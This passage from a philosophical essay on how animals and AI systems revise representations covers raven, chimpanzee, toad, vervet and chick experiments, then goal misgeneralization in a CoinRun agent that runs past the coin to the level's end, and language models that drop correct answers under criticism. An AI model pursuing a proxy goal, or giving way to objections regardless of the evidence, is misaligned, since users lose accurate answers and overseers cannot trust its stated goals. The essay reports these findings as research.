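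Karg and colleagues reply that when a chimpanzee chose between the boxes, both lids seemed, from its side, to block the experimenter's view. To work out that she could see through the mesh, it might have to imagine how the lid looked from her side. In children, the ability to take another's perspective in this way is closely related to understanding false belief. But a later study raises doubts about whether chimpanzees can do this. *Differing views* found that they could predict a competitor's choice when they shared its preference, but not when they had no preference themselves and had to understand its mistaken view. Six-year-old children succeeded. The chimpanzees with the boxes may simply have remembered that the mesh was see-through, much as they might remember that a particular branch was weak.

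The philosopher Kristin Andrews suggested in 2005 that an animal in the goggles experiment might learn what one can do while wearing each pair, rather than what one can see. This fits the ravens well. At the peephole they learned how to find somebody else's hidden food, and a raven that represented an open peephole as a place from which others can raid its caches would have good reason to guard them. Buckner's own explanation is very similar, although he describes the ravens as representing seeing. He suggests that they paid close attention to their own opportunities for theft and grouped the peephole with the open window because both provided such opportunities.

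Bugnyar and colleagues base the more ambitious description on a proposal by the psychologist Andrew Whiten. He suggests that an animal represents a mental state when it groups a variety of causes and effects under a common internal code and can use that code in new situations. The ravens linked two different situations, an open window with another raven in view and an open peephole with another raven only in earshot, to two different precautions. This is good evidence for a common code, but the code might stand for "at risk of theft" instead of "seen".

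Stephen Butterfill and Ian Apperly's idea of a minimal theory of mind supplies another candidate. An animal with this simpler ability represents "encountering", a relation between an agent and an object in the agent's field of view, and can learn that others go after food they have encountered. Bugnyar and colleagues point out that the ravens would have to represent possible encounters with a competitor they could not see. Kano and colleagues add that animals limited to this ability should fail when a false belief is about what an object is rather than where it is. So this candidate, at least, leads to different predictions from full-blown belief.

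Heyes, who appeals to general processes such as attention, raised three objections of another kind to a study in which infants wore either opaque or see-through blindfolds before watching a film. Infants with the see-through blindfold might have found it less distracting and so seen more of what happened, the cloth might have resembled familiar household materials, and the experimenter might have behaved differently with each blindfold. Kano and colleagues answered all three. Their two groups of apes attended equally to the barrier and to the object's movements, the cloth was not a kind usually seen at the apes' facilities, and the same experimenters performed the same actions with both barriers. Objections like Heyes's are useful because experimenters can check them. The line-of-sight reading is harder to check because it predicts the same looking as the rival reading.

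Halina, in *Inference and Error in Comparative Psychology*, thinks that sceptics give too much weight to alternatives that merely fit the data. She argues that a result supports a hypothesis only if the test would probably have gone against it had it been false. If scales register only changes of a kilogram or more, an unchanged reading after a marathon is good evidence that a runner did not lose five kilograms, but it is not evidence that she did not lose half a kilogram. Sceptics say that behaviour-reading is compatible with both the animals' successes and their failures, so Halina concludes that the experiments have not tested it and cannot support it.

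That is a fair complaint against sceptics who claim the results as evidence for their own view. But the scales also show a problem for Halina's side. If an animal that represents lines of sight would act exactly like one that represents seeing, the experiment is too insensitive to tell the two apart. A positive result then doesn't favour "seeing", and more experiments of the same kind would not help.

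Experimenters can make the test more sensitive by separating seeing from line of gaze. Lurz recommends mirrors, because one can see an object in a mirror without looking straight at it. Kano and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Lurz, Carla Krachun and others, in which chimpanzees gestured to humans in mirrors, as evidence against the line-of-sight reading. So Lurz does not think the question is beyond the reach of experiment.

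### Two views of the same enclosure

Buckner has sketched another experiment, which no one has run yet. The subordinate chimpanzee would never see all the relevant signs at once, so it would be harder to say, as Lurz does, that it perceives line of gaze as a single relation.

He imagines an enclosure whose floor rises to a ridge in the middle, where the food lies. From its starting position, the subordinate can see the barriers that block the dominant's view, but not the food. From a second position, it can see the food but not the barriers, and it cannot see the dominant's eyes from either position. To choose the safer piece of food, it must remember where the barriers were and combine this with where the food is. The subordinate would already have competed for food in the ordinary experiment with barriers, so the new one would test whether it could transfer what it had learned.

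Buckner thinks it would be tortured to explain a success by saying that the subordinate perceived the dominant's line of gaze, because neither position provides all the signs needed to work it out. He seems right that this would not be perception. But a chimpanzee with a good memory for places could work out whether a barrier stood between the dominant's door and the food without representing seeing. A success would count against Lurz's suggestion that line of gaze is a single perceived cue, and the sceptic would have to credit the chimpanzee with a more complicated inference, but it would not show that the inference was about what the dominant sees.

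### Transfer without correction

None of these experiments was designed to show an animal that it had made a mistake, which is what a revision test requires. The ravens' behaviour did not depend significantly on the order of the trials, so there is no sign that they had to learn caution from losing food near a peephole. Buckner suggests that during training they were pleasantly surprised to find they could use the peephole to steal, and that this surprise led them to group the peephole with the window. But the experimenters did not measure surprise, and the ravens discovered that they could steal through the hole, not that they had been wrong about what another raven could see.

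The results therefore support Buckner's proposal only indirectly. He claims they show that "seeing" was the right content all along, even before the ravens knew about peepholes. His theory does predict that a state about seeing could become linked to a new cue, but someone who thinks evolution or past learning gave the state that content would expect the same. The experiment cannot favour Buckner's theory over theirs because it does not show where the ravens' corrections would lead.

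The chimpanzees did get some evidence of error, but only as a side effect of the contest's rules. Whenever a chimpanzee reached into the box that the experimenter could see into, the experimenter pulled the food away. A chimpanzee with the average success rate lost the food this way 10 or 11 times in 24 trials. Yet the chimpanzees did not choose the opaque box significantly more often in the second session than in the first, or on the last trial than on the first. Karg and colleagues use this to argue that the animals had not simply learned during the test which lid to choose. The result is less helpful to Buckner, who expects an animal that represents what others see to improve when it keeps getting caught. He could reply that 24 trials are too few, or that the chimpanzees could not tell from losing the food what had given them away.

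## Experiments that show the animal it was wrong

If the chimpanzees had learned to choose the opaque box after losing their food a few dozen times, we would still have to ask what had changed. They might have corrected the representation behind the mistake, so that it tracked the same thing more accurately. They might have acquired a new representation and kept the old one. Or they might have changed only what they did, while representing the situation as before. Evidence that they had corrected the old representation would best support Buckner's proposal.

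Buckner's daughter called her first tiger a big kitty. If she no longer did so a month later, she might have corrected her representation of cats, in which case it was about cats all along and she now gives more weight to size and stripes. Or she might have acquired a new concept, of tigers, in which case her old concept may have covered anything with fur, whiskers and a tail. Or she might have noticed that adults laugh when she says "kitty" at the tiger cage, and stopped saying it while still thinking that the tiger is a kitty.

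Buckner thinks that the child who mistook a tiger for a cat corrects her old concept, as most children would. Her knowledge of the fur, whiskers and tails of domestic cats explains why she made this mistake and not some other. If her concept had covered tigers too, we could not explain her remark by saying that she thought the tiger looked like a cat. He adds that adults make similar mistakes when they first see an ocelot or a civet.

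These reasons draw on what she had learned before the visit and on what most children learn after it. To find out what happened in a particular child, we would have to observe how she changed, and especially in which direction. Suppose she used to call nine in ten cats and six in ten tigers "kitty". If she now uses the word for nine in ten cats and one in ten tigers, she has become better at telling them apart. If she now uses it for five in ten cats and three in ten tigers, she has mostly become more reluctant to say it.

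We could also test whether the change transfers to cases nobody has taught her about. If she has corrected her concept, she should also hesitate to call a leopard a kitty, and should stop expecting a tiger to miaow or enjoy being stroked. If she has learned only what to say in front of tigers, she would do neither. Finally, we could check whether she still expects kitties to purr and drink milk without having to learn this again. If so, she is probably using her old concept more accurately, since with a new concept of house cats she would have to acquire those expectations somehow.

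Tigers belong to the cat family, which complicates the example. In a few years somebody will presumably teach her this, and she would then have stopped counting tigers as cats and later started again. It is not obvious which of these revisions determines what she meant at three. Buckner could say that by then she has two concepts, one of house cats and one of the cat family, since he allows that a concept can split. He also allows that an unlikely series of revisions can change a concept's content. It is therefore not enough to show that the same state persisted through the change, because it might have come to be about something else.

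### Would a frog go on snapping forever?

Frogs and toads do sometimes stop responding to false prey, so Fodor's claim that frogs would go on snapping at pellets forever needs checking. If he was right, then by the principle Buckner sums up as "fool me indefinitely, shame on my contents", the state that controls the frog's tongue has no forward-looking content.

In 1978 Jörg-Peter Ewert and W. Kehl tested common toads with cardboard dummies. Wang and Ewert (1992), in *Configurational pattern discrimination responsible for dishabituation in common toads Bufo bufo (L.)*, used the same method. A toad sits in a glass cylinder while a motor moves a piece of black cardboard, usually 20 mm long and 5 mm high, around it. The cardboard moves lengthwise, like a worm, and the toad keeps turning to follow it. Wang and Ewert chose keen hunters that made 20 to 40 turns in the first minute of a preliminary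 test. A toad that made fewer than three turns in a minute counted as having lost interest, and an experiment usually lasted 40 to 60 minutes.

Toads eventually stop chasing a dummy. Biologists call this gradual loss of response to a repeated stimulus habituation. If the toad were correcting a mistake, having found out that the cardboard is not prey, we would expect it to go on ignoring the dummy in a new place and not to lose interest in real prey in the same way. According to Wang and Ewert, frogs and toads also habituate rapidly to real prey that keeps moving in one place, and they respond again when the same prey or dummy appears somewhere else. Habituation can reduce the response to flies as well as to pellets, so it does not make the toad's state track flies any better.

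It may still be useful. Wang and Ewert suggest that it keeps toads from repeatedly approaching leaves moving in the wind or objects floating on water, which would help even an animal that could not tell a leaf from a worm.

Ewert and Kehl also found that toads can tell apart things that they hunt equally keenly. They used eight shapes of the same length and height, including triangles with and without dots. Toads that had not yet habituated to any of them hunted all eight about equally. But once a toad had habituated to one shape, some of the others revived its response. If shape A revived the response of a toad habituated to shape B, then B usually did not revive the response of a toad habituated to A. Novelty alone can't explain this difference, because the toad saw a new shape in both cases.

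The result counts against choosing "small dark moving speck" on the grounds that a toad can discriminate nothing finer, but it doesn't support "fly" either. All the shapes were cardboard, so no preference among them could bring the toad closer to food. Wang and Ewert also found that the preference between one triangle and its mirror image reversed when they used white shapes on a black background. A worm is just as edible against either background, so the preference seems to reflect how the toad's visual system handles edges.

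In another test, toads that had habituated to a triangle saw its mirror image for 30 seconds and hunted it eagerly. When the first triangle came back, they ignored it again. They had learned about one pattern but were still ready to hunt others, which looks more like a changed response to a pattern than a better representation of prey. Wang and his colleague Michael Arbib had already proposed a model of the toad's brain in which one system distinguishes these shapes and a separate one determines what broadly counts as prey.

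Amphibians are capable of more than habituation, which is one of the simplest forms of learning. In 1932 J. Pache managed to teach only one of 14 tree frogs, and none of 19 grass and water frogs, to tell a triangle from a disc. But Wang and Ewert think later experiments have disproved amphibians' reputation as poor learners. In some, frogs and toads learned which arm of a maze to choose, and then learned to reverse the choice.

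Even when a toad learns from reward, a change in its behaviour can mislead us about what it has learned. Mesich, Reynolds and colleagues (2021), in *Recovery-from-extinction effects in an anuran amphibian*, trained fire-bellied toads to catch prey in a particular setting, then let the response fade, which psychologists call extinction. The response came back when the toads returned to the original setting, but not when they only encountered the reward again. Some of the original learning had survived, though someone who had watched only the extinction might have concluded that the toads had given up their earlier expectation.

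### Stinging bees and harmless copies

A sting gives a toad clearer evidence of a mistake than a piece of cardboard does. Cott (1936), in *The Effectiveness of Protective Adaptations in the Hive Bee*, starved 34 common toads for a week, then offered them only hive bees, twice a day for seven days. Many came to refuse the bees. In 1960 Lincoln Brower, Jane Van Zandt Brower and Peter Westcott reported that toads stung by bumblebees afterwards refused both bumblebees and robber flies, which look like bumblebees but are good to eat. The toads still took other insects.

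Has such a toad become better at tracking food? Suppose it meets 40 ordinary flies, 40 bumblebees and 20 robber flies. Before it is stung, it snaps at all 100, and afterwards it snaps only at the ordinary flies.

| If the state represents | Correct snaps before | Correct snaps after | Missed after |
|---|---|---|---|
| harmless food | 60 of 100 | 40 of 40 | 20 of 60 |
| an insect that doesn't look like a bee | 40 of 100 | 40 of 40 | none |

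After the stings, the toad makes no mistaken snaps under either description. The only difference is that it now misses some harmless food. "Insect that doesn't look like a bee" therefore fits the result better, though it would be odd to attribute that content to a toad that had never met a bee.

A toad that leaves robber flies alone also never finds out that they are harmless, so it gets no further errors to learn from. The fox that mistook decoys for ducks, by contrast, kept meeting silent decoys, and its expectation became a little more accurate each time. The toad may therefore learn only what a bee looks like, even if it could have learned to tell bees from robber flies.

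People who back away from hoverflies can still have a concept of a wasp, so refusing a good mimic does not by itself count against the more ambitious content. More revealing evidence came in 1965, when the Browers reported that toads avoided honeybees and their fly mimics more when the insects had wings than when the experimenters had removed the wings. A bee without wings can still sting, so the toads were partly responding to the wings, or perhaps the buzzing, rather than to the danger.

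Fodor was therefore wrong if he meant that these animals never change their behaviour after a mistake. But what they learn seems specific to particular patterns and places. Buckner's verdict on the frog still holds if it is weakened to the claim that these experiments have so far given no good evidence that the state that makes the frog snap is becoming a better indicator of flies, or even of food.

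### Monkeys that stop heeding one caller

Transfer can be more informative in animals that respond to each other's calls. Vervet monkeys give a long trill, or "wrr", when they notice a neighbouring group, and a harsh "chutter" when an encounter with one becomes aggressive. In 1988 Dorothy Cheney and Robert Seyfarth reported experiments with wild vervets in Kenya. They used a hidden loudspeaker to repeatedly play one monkey's call about another group when no other group was there, until the listeners paid little attention to it.

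The experimenters then played the same monkey's other call about neighbouring groups. It sounded quite different, but the listeners largely ignored it too. They responded more strongly when it came from another monkey. In tests with predator alarm calls, listeners that had got used to one monkey's false leopard alarms still responded to her eagle alarm.

The monkeys did not respond to the second call about neighbours, even though it was a new sound, so they had not merely become bored with a sound. They also had not stopped trusting the caller altogether, because they still responded to her eagle alarm. Their learning was limited to one caller and one subject. This is good evidence that vervets group calls by something other than how they sound.

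The vervets might have grouped the calls by what to do on hearing them, rather than by what the calls are about. Both calls about neighbours give a listener reason to look around for other monkeys. Leopard and eagle alarms require different responses, since vervets run into trees to escape leopards but look up or hide in bushes when there is an eagle. To test whether a call about neighbours means "another group is near" or "look out in that direction", an experimenter would need two calls about the same thing that require different responses.

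The monkeys still responded to other monkeys' calls, so the false calls changed how far they relied on one caller, not what they took a wrr to mean. Buckner's definition concerns a state that comes to indicate something better, and the experiment does not show that the listeners became better at detecting other groups by using any new sign. The evidence about content comes from how far their distrust spread.

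### Chicks that chase their food away

Failures to learn can also be evidence. In 1986 Wayne Hershberger reported an experiment with chicks that had learned to feed from a particular cup. He put each chick in a runway where the cup moved in the same direction as the chick but twice as fast, so the cup drew away when the chick approached and caught up when it walked away. The chick could therefore eat only by walking away from the food, but the chicks mostly went on chasing the cup.

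Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson used Hershberger's experiment in a 1990 paper about when we should explain an animal's action by its beliefs and desires. They argued that such an action must be sensitive to its results. If a chick approached the food because it believed that this would get it there, it should have stopped once approaching drove the food away. The chicks did not stop, so their approach did not seem to depend on such a belief.

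One could argue in the chicks' defence that, ever since they hatched, walking towards a thing has brought them closer to it. A belief with that much support might survive many contrary experiences. People can also take a long time to adjust when they have to guide their hands in a mirror. Buckner ties content to the revisions that are likely in the animal's environment, and chicks do not normally encounter food that retreats at twice their speed. It is unclear what his theory implies about a belief that the animal would revise only in an apparatus like this.

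Even if Heyes and Dickinson are right, the result is about the consequences of walking, not about what the chick thought was in front of it. The chick would have chased the cup whether it represented the cup as food or only as a familiar shape. In other situations, chicks can revise very quickly. After one peck at a bitter bead, a day-old chick will often avoid similar beads. We therefore can't classify a whole animal as able or unable to learn from its errors, so a revision test has to identify which of the animal's states the error is evidence against.

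### Chimpanzees that change their minds

*Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs* (Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the clearest evidence that animals respond to counter-evidence. Its five experiments, at the Ngamba Island sanctuary in Uganda, examined how chimpanzees revise a belief about where food is. Nautilus reports that groups of 15 to 23 chimpanzees took part.

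Projeto GAP's *Chimpanzees change their minds based on evidence, demonstrating, like us, rational thinking* (2025) reprints the procedure for the first two experiments. In one condition of the first experiment, the experimenter gave weak evidence by shaking one of two boxes so that a piece of wood inside it rattled, and the chimpanzee chose a box. The experimenter then gave strong evidence by turning the other box round to show its contents through a glass pane, and the chimpanzee chose again. In the other condition, the strong evidence came first.

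In the second experiment, the strong evidence was a rattle, which the experimenter made by shaking a box with a plastic capsule of peanuts inside. The weak evidence was traces of food behind the other box. Some trials had only one piece of evidence and one choice, after which the chimpanzee received whatever was in the box it had chosen. The chimpanzees could never tell in advance which choice would count, so they had a reason to take the first one seriously.

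Schleihauf and colleagues compared the animals' choices with a formal model of rational belief revision. Projeto GAP describes the model as Bayesian, which means that it multiplies the odds on each possibility by the strength of the evidence. The principle for two boxes, A and B, is:

odds on A after the evidence = odds on A before × strength of the evidence for A

Suppose, with invented figures, that hearing a rattle from a box triples the odds that it holds food, and glimpsing food in it multiplies them by 20. The chimpanzee starts with even odds on two boxes. A rattle from box A raises the odds on A to 3 to 1, or 75%. A glimpse of food in box B then divides those odds by 20, to 3 to 20, so the probability of B is 20/23, or about 87%, and the chimpanzee should switch to B. If the glimpse comes first, the probability of B is about 95% and falls to the same 87% after the rattle, so the chimpanzee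 should stay with B.

| A chimpanzee that | Weak evidence first | Strong evidence first |
|---|---|---|
| weighs both pieces of evidence | switches | stays |
| follows the latest clue | switches | switches |
| sticks to its first choice | stays | stays |

Only the first strategy predicts a difference between the two conditions. *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), a conference abstract on this research, reports that 15 chimpanzees were significantly more likely to switch when the weak evidence came first, both in the first experiment (χ² = 14.03, P < 0.001) and in the second (χ² = 20.52, P < 0.001).

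IFLScience reports that across all five experiments the chimpanzees made the rational choice two to three times as often as the other, or about 67% to 75% of the time. Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do* says they almost always chose the box the model predicted, which seems too generous.

A simpler strategy could still explain these two results. The animals might have found the sight of food more attractive than a rattle, and a rattle more attractive than crumbs, and gone to whichever box had the most attractive sign, without having to think of any sign as evidence. The later experiments are harder to explain this way. *The evolution of rationality* covers the third, which used three containers. An animal that abandons one of two containers can only go to the other, so adding a third let the researchers see whether the animal also distinguished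 between the remaining options. They also varied whether the second piece of evidence was new or redundant, because a rational learner should not become more confident by counting the same evidence twice.

### The stone in the box

The most demanding experiment gave the chimpanzees evidence about whether their earlier evidence was still good. In one version, an animal heard something rattle in a box and chose that box. The experimenter then took out either a stone or a leaf. A stone could have made the noise, so the rattle was no longer a reason to expect food, but a leaf could not have made it, so the rattle was as good a sign as before.

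In the visual version, the animal chose a box after seeing what looked like food through blurry glass. The experimenter then revealed either a screen with a picture of an apple glued to it or a transparent screen. The picture showed that the animal might not have seen any food, while the transparent screen left its original evidence intact.

In *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees*, 22 chimpanzees were significantly more likely to switch after the stone or the picture than after the leaf or the transparent screen (χ² = 16.27, P < 0.001). The effect did not differ detectably between hearing and sight (P = 0.743). Jan Engelmann, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that nobody on the team had expected the animals to manage it.

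The model can also explain this. Suppose again that a rattle triples the odds that a box contains food, because boxes with food rattle more often than boxes without. Once the chimpanzee sees the stone, it should expect a rattle whether or not the box also contains food. The rattle then no longer affects the odds, and the probability of food falls from 75% back to 50%. The chimpanzee has no new evidence for the other box, but it has much less reason to stay with this one. A fixed preference for rattling boxes would not produce this change.

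Engelmann (2025) concludes that chimpanzees explicitly represent the "evidential relation", which he describes as the causal connection between evidence and hypothesis. A more modest description is that a chimpanzee understands that stones make a noise in boxes and concludes that this noise came from the stone, without thinking of the noise as evidence for anything. It would still have to keep track of why it had expected food, which is more than the toads needed to do. The experiment does not settle whether the chimpanzee thinks "the stone made the noise" or "the noise was not good evidence", a choice that resembles the one between line of gaze and seeing.

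Other studies make it more likely that chimpanzees keep track of their earlier belief when they revise it. Jones and Call (2024), in *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong*, let chimpanzees choose one of two cups and then offered them a smaller but certain reward in exchange. The chimpanzees accepted more often when they had not seen where the food went. In *Great apes and human children rationally monitor their decisions*, apes received new evidence that conflicted with equally strong earlier evidence. They checked again, looking first where they had originally believed the food was, rather than simply adopting the belief that the new evidence supported.

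The conference abstract also describes an experiment in which a competitor made the opposite choice to the subject, a chimpanzee. The subject could see whether the competitor had based its choice on evidence, even when the subject could not see that evidence. Chimpanzees changed their minds more often when only the competitor had strong evidence than when only the subject had it (P = 0.043). This result is weaker support than the others. The line-of-gaze explanation also applies to it if the subjects judged the competitor's access to the evidence by where the competitor was looking.

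### Changing a belief and correcting a concept

A chimpanzee that switches boxes has changed its mind about which box holds the apple, but its concept of an apple may be the same as before. In the first two experiments, we could replace "apple" with "apple-looking thing" in the chimpanzee's beliefs before and after the switch and predict the same choices. Those experiments are good evidence that chimpanzees weigh evidence, but we can learn very little from them about which of the rival contents their concepts have.

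A chimpanzee that wanted only something that looked like an apple would have had no reason to leave the picture. Nor would one that wanted only a rattle have had reason to leave the box with a stone in it, since that box still rattles when shaken. The chimpanzees tended to leave, which suggests that they had treated the look and the rattle as signs of something else. This counts against the most modest descriptions of what they were looking for.

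The experiment leaves several other interpretations open. A sceptic could propose that the chimpanzees represent "thing that looks like an apple close up and isn't flat", which excludes the picture. The experiment also can't distinguish "apple" from "food" or "something good to eat", because whatever the chimpanzees hoped to find would have been all three. Christopher Krupenye, who was not involved in the study, accepts that the animals reflect on their evidence but told Scientific American that he is agnostic about what they are thinking when they do. He says it is unclear how they could represent the kind of proposition that makes up a human belief without language, and that they may think mainly in pictures.

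The switches also happen within a single trial, so they cannot show whether the chimpanzees get better at recognising apples. To test that, experimenters could let them make mistakes with wax apples over several weeks, then test them on painted wooden apples they had never seen. They would also need to include real apples in unfamiliar colours. A chimpanzee that rejected the wooden apples but accepted the real ones would have improved in the direction Buckner's theory predicts. One that rejected both would only have become wary of anything unusual.

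## Correcting and retraining artificial systems

Artificial systems are in one respect easier to test for revision than chimpanzees. An experimenter can expose a network to thousands of errors in an afternoon, and can also copy it, correct each copy differently and compare the results. But an experimenter can correct a network in at least three ways, and the network's responses to them are not equally good evidence of what it represents.

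| Kind of correction | Where the error comes from | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Further training on its own predictions | the next input | the weights |
| Retraining from outside | a reward or label | the weights |
| Correction in conversation | somebody's objection | only the activity during that conversation |

Buckner's definition covers further training on a network's own predictions, but not retraining by an outside teacher. Outside retraining is still a good place to start, because it has produced a clear case of a system whose training fitted two descriptions equally well.

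### The agent that ran past the coin

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to dodge enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained networks to play it by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour leads to reward. Only reaching the coin earned points, and it earned 10 and ended the level. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall.

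"Get the coin" and "get to the end of the level" therefore both fitted every reward the agent received, much as "fly" and "speck" both fit what the frog snaps at in the surroundings Fodor describes. The experimenters then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end.

The number of coins an agent collects can be misleading, because an agent heading for the end of the level will sometimes run into one. In a later rerun, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may not reflect a desire for coins, since the trained agent may only have been better at avoiding monsters and lava.

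Langosco and colleagues also tried to find out what the agent was pursuing instead. The agent had two parts: an actor, which chose the moves, and a critic, which estimated how much reward lay ahead. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no detectable difference. When the experimenters let the agent pass through the end wall, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, where the coin had usually been in training, but the actor kept moving right and went through the wall all 114 times it got there. The critic's estimates fit the goal "reach the wall" better, while the actor's moves fit "move right" better, so there may be no single answer to what the whole agent was pursuing.

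Some agents did learn to go for the coin. When just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, agents were much better at finding moved coins in the test, and a larger share helped more. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could later find them anywhere in the level. A maze game needed more variety in training. Langosco and colleagues first trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner, then trained others with the cheese placed at random in a region around that corner. The agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

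The agents that succeeded were different from the original agent and had encountered moved coins during their own training. Their success shows what that training can produce, but we can't conclude from it that the original agent, which lacked that training, had represented coins all along.

Even retraining the original agent would not settle what it had represented beforehand. Suppose we made two copies of it, moved the coins for both, and rewarded one for touching the coin and the other for touching the end wall. With enough training, the first would presumably learn to seek coins and the second to seek walls. If the result of retraining revealed what the original agent had represented, we would have to conclude from the first copy that it had represented coins and from the second that it had represented walls. But the copies would differ only because we chose different rewards.

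Training does use the critic's prediction errors, but the agent could not detect those errors itself, because it received only the picture on the screen and not the reward. The training program recorded the reward, compared it with the critic's prediction and used the error to change the weights.

Comparing learning speeds might be more informative. If the original agent learned to seek coins much faster than some other object it had seen equally often, its earlier training had probably given it a way to recognise coins. That still wouldn't show that the agent was mistaken about coins when it ran past one, since an agent can recognise an object without seeking it.

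### What a model adds to a few examples

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, make better use of outside labels. They study foundation models, which are trained on a general prediction task and can then be adapted to more specific ones. The researchers adapt a model to a new task using very few labelled examples, then test how it extends them to new cases. They still decide the right answers for the examples, but the model supplies the answers for the new cases. Its tendency to extend limited data in a particular way is its inductive bias.

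One of their tests used Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing tiles on a board of 64 squares. Several kinds of network learned to predict the next move from lists of earlier moves, without ever seeing a board. Their top prediction was legal about 90% of the time or more. Such a network might track the board, or it might track only which moves are legal next. These are different because two different boards can allow the same moves.

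The test had three steps:

1. Assign each board the label 0 or 1 at random. Two sequences of moves that lead to the same board get the same label.
2. Give the network 100 labelled sequences and train it further to predict the labels.
3. Ask it to label new sequences. Repeat the procedure with 100 different sets of labels.

A network that bases its labels on the board should give the same label to move sequences that end in the same board, and often give different labels to sequences that end in different boards. Vafa and colleagues scored each tendency on a scale where 0 is no better than an uninformative model and 1 is perfect. Both scores are necessary because a network that gave every sequence the same label would treat identical boards alike without distinguishing different ones.

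The transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for distinguishing different ones. A transformer with no earlier training on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict moves had not made the network rely more on the board. The other four kinds of network became better at treating identical boards alike after that training, but worse at distinguishing different ones.

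All the networks were more likely to mistakenly give two different boards the same label if the boards allowed the same next moves. When the researchers trained one network to reconstruct the whole board, it often got squares wrong, but the incorrect board frequently allowed the same moves as the real one, which was enough for it to play legally.

This test can separate the rival contents better than most of the animal experiments could. "The board" and "the legal next moves" predict different mistakes, and the networks' mistakes fit the more modest content, "the legal next moves", better. However, Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have to specify the groupings they want to compare. A third grouping that nobody has thought of might fit the networks' behaviour even better.

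### Planets without gravity

The other main test concerned the movement of planets. In the seventeenth century Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict where they would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the planet and the sun:

F ∝ m₁m₂/r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them, so doubling the distance divides the force by four.

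Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions. It predicted the next positions almost perfectly, even in solar systems it had not seen. They then gave it the true force at 1% of the points in our own solar system and trained it to predict the force at the others, but it did poorly. They also trained it on forces from 10,000 solar systems and searched for the formula that best described its predictions. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples. None resembled Newton's law, and three did not include distance at all. A comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law every time.

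The transformer could evidently predict orbits without being disposed to learn about forces. This is not surprising on Buckner's theory. A network that already predicts positions almost perfectly gets very little evidence of error, so its own errors would do little to move it from Kepler's regularity to Newton's. Similarly, the fox on a pond without decoys had no reason to stop relying on shape.

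Two follow-up studies from 2026 question what the failure shows. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute it partly to how the transformer received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, each with its own symbol. The transformer began with no information about which intervals were neighbours, and even after extensive training it had learned their positions only roughly. It could therefore hardly calculate a force that depends on distance.

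Liu and colleagues gave their transformers ordinary numerical coordinates instead, and added noise to the training data to keep small errors from accumulating. They report that what a transformer learned then depended on how many past positions it could use. A transformer with a long history fitted an ellipse to the earlier positions and continued the curve, as Kepler might have done, while one limited to the most recent positions came to represent Newtonian forces.

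A standard approximation shows why a short history could have this effect. Over a short time step Δt:

next position ≈ current position + (current position − previous position) + acceleration × Δt²

The last term is the effect of gravity. Without it, the planet would repeat its previous step in a straight line. Two positions are too few to fit an ellipse, so a transformer given only those two must compute the sun's pull to predict the next one.

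This result is useful to Buckner because it shows that learners can settle on different regularities while correcting the same kind of error about the same kind of orbit. But it means that a claim about where learning will lead has to specify how the learner works and how much it can take in at once, as well as its environment.

It also supports a warning in *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) that a system can fail a task without lacking the ability the task was meant to measure. Language models have had trouble counting the r's in "strawberry", but they receive the word in chunks, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", without direct access to its letters. The 7,000 separate symbols may have handicapped the transformer in a similar way. This explanation works less well for Othello, where the squares really are separate and the networks received one symbol for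 each.

In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) raise the more general objection that retraining can destroy the knowledge it is supposed to reveal. In their tests on orbits and fluids, some simple readings from unchanged networks correlated above 0.90 with the correct physical quantities. After retraining, the correlation could fall to about 0.05. When they repeated the orbital experiment, the retrained network had stopped using speed and distance, which change along an orbit, and relied on constants such as mass. This fits the results of Vafa and colleagues, since the three formulas that omitted distance contained only masses.

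A network may not use all the information that an outsider can read from it, so these readings don't prove that it represented forces. Vafa and colleagues could also reply that a tendency to discard distance when learning about forces is the kind of bias they wanted to find. But the objection still matters for revision tests. If correcting a system can damage the state being tested, its behaviour after a long correction may be a poor guide to what it represented before. Experimenters would need to keep an unaltered copy and examine the early stages of the change as well as its result.

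### Giving way to an objection

People most often correct a language model by telling it that it is wrong. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, studied how three models, Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview, change their answers. They measured a model's confidence in an answer without leaving it any memory of having given that answer, which is impossible with a person.

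The three models tested showed two biases that seem to conflict. The models became more confident in an answer because they had chosen it, and this made them less likely to change it. But they also gave far more weight to advice that contradicted their answer than to advice that supported it. Newer models have replaced them and may behave differently.

Schleihauf and colleagues' chimpanzees roughly followed a rule for combining evidence, and that rule shows why the second bias is a mistake. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has 80% confidence in its answer to a question with two options, so the odds are 4 to 1. An adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. The model should divide its odds by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, which leaves about 1.7 to 1. Its confidence should fall to 63%, and it should keep its answer. If it divided the odds by 10 instead, its confidence would fall to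 29% and it would switch.

A model that gives in to objections too easily can become less accurate as it revises its answers. Suppose it answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, then abandons half its answers, right and wrong alike, when someone objects to all of them. It loses 35 correct answers and gains 15, leaving it with 50. If it had abandoned only 5 of the correct answers and 20 of the wrong ones, it would have finished with 85. An experimenter who objected only to wrong answers would see improvement in both cases, and could not tell a model that recognised its mistakes from one that gave in to any objection.

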